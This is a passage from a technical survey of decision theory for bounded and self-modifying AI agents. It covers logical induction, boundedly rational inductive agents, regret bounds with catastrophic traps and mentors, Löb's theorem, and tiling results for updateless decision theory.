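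Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep maximization but change what the agent believes. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a very bad reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose from untested strategies. Suppose its familiar behavior earns 0.9, L is 1,000, and it believes a new scheme has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in −L. Even if the scheme would otherwise earn the maximum of 1, its expected reward is slightly below zero, so the agent keeps its familiar behavior. A larger L makes the agent more cautious. If the value the agent predicts falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes control.

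Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor shrinks toward zero, even though it asks mentors to explore less and less often. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, will never be the first to cause an event that a sufficiently simple program could detect. If building a maximizer were such an event, the agent would not build one until a mentor had done so. This assurance about successors is stronger than a quantilizer's, but it requires a simple test for what counts as a maximizer. The analysis draws on the theory behind AIXI, so it addresses the danger of extreme strategies but leaves the problem of limited computing power unsolved.

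## Judging an agent by what it learns

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use this choice to show where standard decision theory fails a bounded agent. Standard decision theory only advises computing the digit, which probably no real agent can do. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, but if the digit happens to be 1, a program that blindly takes the digit does better on this decision than one that reasons carefully and takes the 0.6.

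A useful standard for a single decision like this is hard to find. Only luck lets an agent meet a standard that demands the better option, and a standard that accepts any reasonable guess requires some account of which guesses are reasonable. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no theory can tell an agent how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. They consider an endless series of decisions instead. An agent that keeps facing choices like this one, with a new digit each time, can learn that about half the digits are 1 and that it should take the 0.6.

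### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI had already taken this approach to beliefs. They asked how a reasoner without logical omniscience should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted.

They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 percent. Each day the reasoner sets its prices and must buy or sell at them. A separate process slowly adds to a list of proven statements, for example by working through all proofs in order of length.

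Traders are programs that use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of truth values that fits the statements proven by then. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then, and it gains 50 cents on every later purchase.

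A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If it is proven that at least one of two claims is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and own shares worth at least $10.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book requirement, because it protects the reasoner only against opponents with limited computing power.

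Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that lists proven statements. The proof requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Consider the claim "the price of this claim is below 50 cents today". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, since the claim is then true, and sell otherwise, since it is then false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders must change continuously, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither.

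A logical inductor's prices converge to limits that obey the laws of probability. It also learns patterns long before it can check individual cases. Suppose it kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader could sell shares in these claims, waiting for each to settle before selling the next, and gain an average of 5 cents per share. To avoid being exploited, the inductor must move its prices for distant digits toward 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts them better.

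An agent with a logical inductor can estimate how likely its own search is to succeed, which the Gödel machine cannot do. The inductor can give success a probability between 0 and 1 because "this program finds a plan within a million steps" is a mathematical claim. If a third of similar searches succeed and no efficient method predicts which ones, the probabilities it assigns to such claims will approach 1/3.

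### Why good beliefs do not settle what to do

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not make decisions. It also cannot choose what to think about, so it cannot focus on the claims that matter for a particular decision.

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices also gets no evidence about options it never takes. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, and uses the prices to estimate what it would receive from each choice. If the prices imply that it would get nothing by taking the $10, it takes the $5. Bets about what would happen if it took the $10 are then void, so the traders responsible for the mistake lose no money. The agent can go on taking the $5 forever without violating the logical induction criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Scott Garrabrant with identifying this kind of failure in 2017.

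The agent could correct the mistake by occasionally choosing at random. But if one of the options is disastrous, even a small chance of taking it is too much. An option may also have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it on purpose, for example if people reward the agent according to what they predict it will do.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues make the agent's choices part of the criterion. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. The list might include every program that runs within a time limit.

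A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its own reward on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, the following average must have no positive limit, and must eventually stay below any positive number:

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T

The second condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must keep testing such a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. If hₜ is the promised reward, the hypothesis's record is:

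Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in which the agent tests it

The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chose, and could avoid having to test anything by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis could promise more. Together, the conditions raise the estimate to whatever some hypothesis reliably delivers and require the agent to earn that much.

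An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids either the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the option yields. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance.

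For example, suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.6 and option B always gives 0.25. Hypothesis A recommends option A and promises 0.6, while hypothesis B recommends option B and promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.1 per round.

| Round | Bid of hypothesis A | Bid of hypothesis B | Option taken | Reward | Wealth of hypothesis B afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
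| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | A | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | A | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | B | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | A | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | A | 0.6 | 0.55 |

After two tests, hypothesis B has a record of −1.3. If the allowance stayed at 0.1, the agent would go on testing it every fourth round. In the full method, the allowances shrink, so the tests become rarer and the agent does not keep overestimating. Each hypothesis's allowances still add up to infinity, so it always accumulates enough for another test eventually. Once the allowance has fallen to 0.001, hypothesis B needs about 350 rounds between tests, and the agent earns about 0.599 per round. If option B really gave a reward of 0.9, hypothesis B would lose nothing when tested and would win every round.

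The promises prevent a bias that would arise if the agent preferred whichever hypothesis had earned more in its tests. Suppose the agent picks one of two numbers each round and receives it as its reward. The numbers are 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. The first hypothesis recommends the larger number. The second recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the larger number if both are below 0.5. If the agent tests the first hypothesis only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first earns 0.4 per round and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first can promise 0.9 in even rounds, and the agent has to test it there.

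The agent's estimate works somewhat like Simon's aspiration level, but it changes according to the hypotheses' records. The agent only has to respond to hypotheses that promise more, whereas a maximizer has to show that no other option is better.

### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction works for any sequence of decisions and rewards, as long as a program can list the hypotheses. If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, up to a constant factor, the agent needs that much time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

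The agent cannot stay within the same computational limit as its hypotheses if, in infinitely many rounds, it has more than one option and gives an estimate below 1. If it could, one of the hypotheses could copy the agent's calculation, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and give an estimate of 1, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

Another theorem covers guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least Lₜ, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate Lₜ. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ, because the reward is never less than what a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ has promised, so the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely many times. So a money pump cannot keep taking money from an agent that could walk away with a sure payoff.

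A similar theorem holds for random options with known averages. It also covers options that only appear random, such as bets on distant digits of pi, if no program with the agent's computing power can find a pattern in them. An agent choosing between such a bet and a guaranteed payoff learns to take the bet when the payoff is below 0.5 and to decline it when the payoff is above 0.5. When all the options are lotteries whose expected values an efficient program can calculate, the agent eventually does as well on average as an expected-utility maximizer.

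The criterion also works in problems where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the option it had not chosen. A BRIA learns to choose the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, because a hypothesis that promises 0.5 for that option never fails.

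Russell and Subramanian leave the search for a good program to a designer, whereas a BRIA learns how to choose. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage, because designing a bounded-optimal program is generally hard and they have a general method for building BRIAs. But a BRIA behaves reasonably only in the long run. The criterion can also leave a lot undecided when two BRIAs play a game, because they can converge on nearly any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure by itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience* uses BRIAs in proofs about self-modification.

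These theorems concern only the reward for the current decision, and the agent ignores how its choice affects later rewards. It can therefore repeat the mistake that psychologists call melioration. In the earlier payment schedule, option A always pays 3 cents more than option B, but each choice of A lowers the next ten payments by 1 cent. A BRIA that can see the current payments has to choose A in nearly every round, because a hypothesis that recommends A and promises its current payment is always right. It ends up earning 3 cents per choice instead of the 10 cents it would get by always choosing B. It could avoid this by treating a whole plan as one option, but then it would need to carry out many plans to learn.

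### Regret bounds

Most theories of learning instead judge an agent by its regret, the reward it has missed by not following the best policy in some set. A regret bound limits how fast regret can grow. If regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, for example, it may be 10 units after 100 rounds but only 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Such a bound measures how fast the agent learns, which the BRIA criterion does not.

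To calculate regret, though, we need to know what the agent would have received from options it did not take. This is a problem when rewards depend on how the agent chooses. In the example where one option gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 1 only if the agent does not take it, an agent that does not randomize has a regret of 0.5 in every round. It either takes the first option, getting 0.5 and missing 1, or takes the second, getting 0 and missing 0.5.

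If the agent can randomize in a way the environment cannot predict, it can make its average regret approach zero. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that low regret can then mean low reward. Suppose the agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 3/4, but has a regret of 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret, but receives only 1/4. This objection applies only when rewards depend on the agent's own probabilities, so regret remains a sensible standard for many ordinary problems.

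The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has made regret bounds central to a research program on the theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, which does well on average across all computable environments but may do badly in a particular one. Kosoy wants a guarantee for every environment the agent considers possible. On this view, an agent has learned a fact if its behaviour is optimal given that fact.

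A guarantee can be weak even when the agent can recover from every mistake. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after it enters a 20-digit binary password, and can start again after every failure. The environment is easy to describe, but with about a million possible passwords, the agent will need about half a million attempts on average. A regret bound therefore cannot depend only on how much information the agent has to learn and how quickly it can move between states.

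Because its computing power is limited, a bounded agent usually has to restrict itself to hypotheses it can simulate, and the real world is too complicated to be one of them. The world may also contain other agents that are simulating this one. Many regret bounds assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, so they do not apply.

One response is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. A hypothesis might specify that a slot machine pays out between 40 and 60 percent of the time, without specifying how the rate varies within that range. The agent can then try to do at least as well as the worst case allows. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower regret bounds for bandit problems with imprecise hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies regret bounds for a broader range of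 decisions. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), which appears in the program of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studies prediction.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) deals with limited computation more directly. It describes a single learner with regret bounds for every data source that a program can imitate within a fixed polynomial time limit. But the learner only makes predictions, and an agent must also deal with the effects of its actions.

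### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent faces two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a good reward forever and the right door to nothing forever. In another, the doors are reversed. An agent with no evidence about which world it is in cannot have low regret in both. Learning theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Kosoy notes that without this assumption, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses.

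In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how dangerous a long-run standard can be. An agent whose performance is certain to approach the best possible in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, in case something better remains undiscovered. If it repeatedly tries something that has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts.

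Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, and they count an agent as incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers an endless supply of nearly perfect rewards, since an agent that recognized such an offer could stop exploring. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the standard, because the standard compares it only with the best policy available from inside the trap.

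The BRIA criterion has the same weakness. If a hypothesis recommends pressing a button and always promises a reward of 1, an agent with a lower estimate has to test it repeatedly. If the button destroys the agent, the first test is fatal. The theory doesn't count this loss, because it assumes that another decision always follows.

An agent can explore more safely if it can ask for help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand some decisions to an advisor in environments with traps. The proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

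In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They multiply these chances instead of adding them, because a single catastrophe ends everything. They prove that in general an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows one of a set of policies that an agent could learn in a problem without catastrophes, both the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks can approach zero.

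The usual regret bound is far too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. Over 10,000 rounds, a total regret of 100 is only 0.01 per round, but if that 0.01 is a chance of catastrophe, the agent is almost certain not to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. To keep the total at 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, the added risk must average one in a million per round. Under the paper's method, the agent acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and asks for help in the rest.

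### A single important choice

These methods need a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster, and an agent facing the first asteroid of its kind may have nobody to ask. Its own experience may not help much either. A BRIA would still satisfy the criterion if we replaced its first million choices with the worst ones available and left its later decisions and rewards unchanged, because a finite number of rounds doesn't affect a long-run average or whether a record falls without limit.

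In the asteroid case, an agent that can already save 3 billion people should keep searching only if its chance of finding a way to save everyone is above 43 percent. A logical inductor can supply a probability, but the theorems do not limit how far that probability may be from a reasonable one on the day of the decision. If the agent has run many similar searches, its estimate may well be good enough. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that there is no computable limit on how long a logical inductor takes to reach reliable prices, so the agent has no general way to tell whether it has learned enough.

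## Whether an uncertain agent can trust its successors

A BRIA can learn from a long series of decisions, but an agent that builds a successor may have to decide whether to trust it before seeing it act. Demanding a proof that the successor will act well seems safest, but a theorem in logic makes such proofs hard to find when the successor reasons the same way as its builder.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The agent cannot predict the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will prove each one safe before taking it. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, the agent needs one more step, which must hold for any action b:

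If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The agent already relies on T's proofs whenever it acts, but it runs into a problem when it tries to prove that they are reliable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, it can also prove P. An agent that could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only true statements, the agent can prove this conditional only for actions that it can also prove safe directly. It would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

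Löb's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. T can prove that S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T can also prove "if T proves P, then P".

1. If T proves S, it also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, it can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves S".
3. From these two results, T proves P. So if T proves S, it proves P.
4. T can follow this reasoning itself. Combining it with "if T proves P, then P", T proves "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S.
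5. T has now proved S, so by step 3 it proves P.

An agent can avoid the problem by using a stronger system, which adds to T an axiom that T's proofs are reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses T. But that successor cannot trust another agent that uses T, so it has to build one with a weaker system, and each generation can trust less than the one before. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid the problem within logic. A program accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe, and a small change restores its trust in itself.

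### What probability changes

Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that acts on expected utility can consider its successor very likely to be reliable without needing to prove it. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not show that such agents tile.

Giving up proofs has a disadvantage, though. Logical proof is monotonic, so new facts never invalidate a proof. If an agent proves that an action yields at least 20, a successor that knows more can still rely on the result. But an expected utility can change with every new fact.

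Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) illustrate the problem with a satisficer whose threshold is 20. An action pays 50 if a coin has landed heads and 10 if it has landed tails. An agent that has not seen the coin calculates:

½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30

The 2013 paper gives this figure as 25, but both numbers are above the threshold. Suppose that one component of the agent suggests actions and another approves them. The first has seen the coin and suggests this action only on tails. The second has not seen the coin, so it compares 30 with 20 and approves. So the agent gets 10 every time it takes the action.

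The other two rules have the same weakness. If the alternative is a guaranteed 25, a maximizer that values the action at 30 will choose the action, and a meliorizer whose current plan is worth 25 will switch to it. An agent that required proof would refuse, because it cannot prove that the action yields at least 20. But it would also refuse if the coin had landed heads and it had no way to find out.

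The second component could treat the suggestion itself as evidence. Since the first component suggests the action only on tails, the expected payoff given the suggestion is 10, and the agent should refuse. This repair requires knowledge of how the first component chooses its suggestions. If it suggests the action with probability h on heads and t on tails, the expected payoff is:

(50h + 10t) / (h + t)

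This reaches 20 only if h is at least a third of t. An agent may have trouble estimating that ratio for a component that is much more capable than its other parts. The components could instead share everything they know, but the agent would then lose much of the benefit of having one component do the other's research.

Extra knowledge in a successor does not by itself cause this failure. Suppose the successor sees the coin and applies the threshold of 20 to what it has learned. On heads it takes the action, for a utility of 50, and on tails it looks for another option. If it can always find an option with an expected utility of at least 20 given everything it knows, the average over everything it might learn is also at least 20, so the original agent can approve the successor. This reasoning assumes that the successor's estimates are right on average, which a bounded agent cannot be sure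 of.

### Small mistakes that grow

Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much a slightly imperfect agent can lose by rewriting itself. Such an agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best ones, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

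In their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and utility one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. The most it can expect from any point onward is therefore 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent always chooses an action within ε of the best. After t steps, its rewrites may have reduced the value it can expect from then on by as much as:

ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

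With γ = 0.9, an agent can lose at most 10. The table compares this agent with two that choose perfectly but have flawed knowledge, using an error size of 0.01 in each case. The formulas are accurate only up to a constant factor, so how the losses change matters more than the exact numbers.

| Step | Imperfect choices | Wrong utility function | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
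| 20 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

Discounting explains the growth. At step 1, a loss of 5 at step 60 counts as about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a rewrite that causes that loss. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself, it would choose again at step 60 and still come within 0.01 of the best.

A perfect optimizer with wrong beliefs also makes mistakes, but it refuses any rewrite that would make it choose worse, because it judges such a rewrite to be a loss. Its original error therefore persists without growing. The same is true if its utility function or discount rate is wrong. If the agent also chooses imperfectly, however, its losses can again grow exponentially.

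These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. With γ = 0.99, the loss would take more than 900 steps to reach its maximum. But the dangerous kind of flaw, choosing imperfectly, is also the most common, because nearly every bounded agent has it.

An agent that accepts anything within ε of the best is a satisficer whose threshold depends on the best available option. A meliorizer that discounts the future can have the same problem. If a rewrite gains 0.02 now and loses 5 at step 60, the meliorizer counts it as an improvement of about 0.01 over staying as it is.

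### A first result with logical inductors

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* presents a theorem about an agent that relies on a logical inductor. On each turn the agent chooses 0 or 1, taking the option the inductor values more highly, and its utility depends on the whole endless sequence of choices. The theorem states that, in the long run, the agent expects no gain from handing a fixed number of its upcoming choices to any efficient program. Because later choices affect total utility less and less, the gain is measured relative to how much the current choice can still change it.

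The proof assumes that the agent learns to expect the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the option it ends up choosing, even if another program made some of its recent choices.

This can fail against an opponent who predicts the agent. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if not. Suppose the agent always loses to a perfect predictor, and after each round it works out what it would have scored by choosing the other side of the coin against the same prediction. It eventually expects ½ from heads and ½ from tails, yet 0 from whichever it actually chooses. Causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would cause, leads to this mismatch.

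The exposition lists further obstacles. The theorem compares the agent only with programs whose choices it could compute in advance, so it does not cover a successor that can out-think its builder. An agent that never makes a certain kind of rewrite also gets no evidence to correct a false belief about such rewrites. An agent that forgets part of its past may later misjudge what has happened and disagree with a decision it made earlier with more information.

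Trusting its successors for a fixed number of steps also does not guarantee that an agent can trust them over a long future. The exposition compares the agent to a swimmer who could reach a distant island by swimming steadily but stays on land because he doubts he will continue at each stroke. An agent that is 99.9 percent confident in each of 5,000 independent steps has only a 0.7 percent chance of completing them all.

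### Updateless decision theory

Even with unlimited computing power, a maximizer may want to rewrite itself. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its probabilities on everything it has observed and then chooses the best action. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, this makes the agent disagree with its earlier self.

A perfect predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth:

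½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45

Once the agent knows the coin landed heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that updates will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore like to rewrite itself as an agent that pays. Sally, the satisficer on the game show, had a similar reason to rewrite herself before her coin toss.

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this disagreement. The agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. It always uses its prior, meaning the probabilities it started with, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues study two versions, where u is utility and E is an average according to the prior:

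- **UDT 1.0** chooses one response at a time. On observing o, it takes the action a with the highest E(u | I respond to o with a).
- **UDT 1.1** chooses a whole policy π at once, the one with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

An agent using the first version of UDT can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice. It knows which try it is on, but by the second it has forgotten its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red can therefore end up with only $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

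*Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of Demski's research program, treats tiling as a severe test for decision theories, because it excludes many that might otherwise look good.

### The three tiling theorems

Each theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so the agent may still be indifferent. In the paper's model, each self-modifying action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to alter its circuits.

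The first theorem, which concerns UDT 1.1, assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, including any behaviour forced by self-modifications. For example, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language. Without such an assumption, the environment could punish agents for staying the same.

The proof is that for any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, in which the agent pretends to make the modifications and then acts as they would have required. By assumption the two policies are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one huge calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it has not already made.

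The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which leaves later responses undecided. It keeps the first assumption and adds that the agent has no coordination problems, meaning that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button example violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press can look worse by itself. Under both assumptions, the agent cannot strictly prefer a self-modifying action, because the matching policy without modification is just as good overall, so its individual responses must look good too. But the second assumption comes close to saying that the agent already considers its own decisions good, and Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable".

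The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others that describe how a UDT 1.0 agent reasons about itself:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces cannot be another self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modification is worth the same as imitating it and then giving the forced response anyway.
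- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects "whichever response my calculation picks as best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific response.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one that looks best alongside the best choice it can make now.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will produce.

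Suppose an agent can decide in advance how it will respond to a later observation, and the possible responses A, B and C are worth 40, 70 and 55. Under fine-grained fairness, forcing B is worth 70, the same as only pretending to force it and then choosing B. Under the other assumptions, the agent also expects at least 70 from leaving the choice to its usual rule. It therefore gains nothing by fixing the response in advance.

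This is closer to what the Vingean principle requires, because the agent relies on a description of how it will choose, without needing to know that it will choose B. The restriction to one forced response is severe, but Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can loosen it considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

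### Where omniscience enters

To trust joint argmax in the example, the agent must value its future choice at 70 or more without having worked out which response that will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A realistic agent might expect its future self to miss B sometimes and value the choice at only 65. Forcing B would then look better by 5, so the agent would rewrite itself to force B.

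The assumption also holds if the agent overestimates the value of its future choices. An agent that mistakenly valued its future choice at 90 would leave itself unmodified too. The theorem therefore shows that the agent is content with its rule, but not that the rule serves it well.

Several assumptions also contain expectations within expectations, because the agent calculates the value of following its own later calculations. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system of probabilities that can describe itself without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

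Demski and colleagues hope to replace these idealizations with logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always deferred to those early beliefs would ignore most of what it later worked out. A variation on counterfactual mugging suggests when the agent should use later information. In this version, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

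In one version, Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the probability of heads, p, and pay only if:

100(1 − p) > 10p

This holds when p is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, so the agent should ignore them and pay. UDT with a good prior gets both versions right, because it uses new evidence unless there is a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they do not yet know how to specify this.

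Demski and colleagues also need to define what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They use the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a sentence describing this list is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability yet. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to give such long sentences probabilities, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs works like an ordinary update on evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more constraints would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. One is that the expected value of a sum must equal the sum of the expected values. Another is that an agent confident in a general claim must be about as confident in each instance of it.

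### Later attempts

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, began when Scott Garrabrant suggested that the theorems might improve if a UDT agent's separate decisions could communicate. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), the first proof sketch was wrong, and several drafts followed. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes the finished paper as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the new paper, any action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent estimates. This is more realistic, since a robot can accidentally damage its own circuits.

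*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned 2026 note, tries to remove the assumption of omniscience from the third theorem. Its first step is sound. If an agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no self-modification can look better by more than ε, because no other step in the original proof amplifies the error. In the example above, the agent values its future choice at 65 instead of 70, so ε is 5 and forcing B looks better by exactly 5.

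The note then uses BRIAs to argue that the error shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the agent faces the same pair of decisions endlessly and each combination of actions has a fixed average payoff. Under the note's assumptions about learning, the agent's average shortfall from the best combination approaches zero. This result is plausible for repeated decisions but doesn't apply to a choice the agent makes only once.

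The later steps are weaker. To compare a self-modification with its harmless imitation, the agent needs accurate estimates of both, and the note argues that experience will correct them. But that experience comes only from actions the agent takes. An agent could pretend to rewrite itself thousands of times, learn exactly what pretending is worth, and still have a false estimate of what would happen if it really rewrote itself. The note also relies on constraints like those that Demski and colleagues only conjecture to be enough.

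Its main theorem also requires that the agent's response to one observation give no information about its response to the other. The note offers two ways to drop this condition. One is to consider only situations in which the agent's current choice is best whatever it does later, but then the agent may settle on an arrangement that is not the best overall. The other is for the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often, which means it will eventually try any combination that is fatal.

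Even if all the proofs worked, they would limit only the agent's average preference for rewriting itself. That average could approach zero even if the agent strongly preferred to rewrite itself on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one such round is enough for a permanent rewrite.

### Which rules the theorems help

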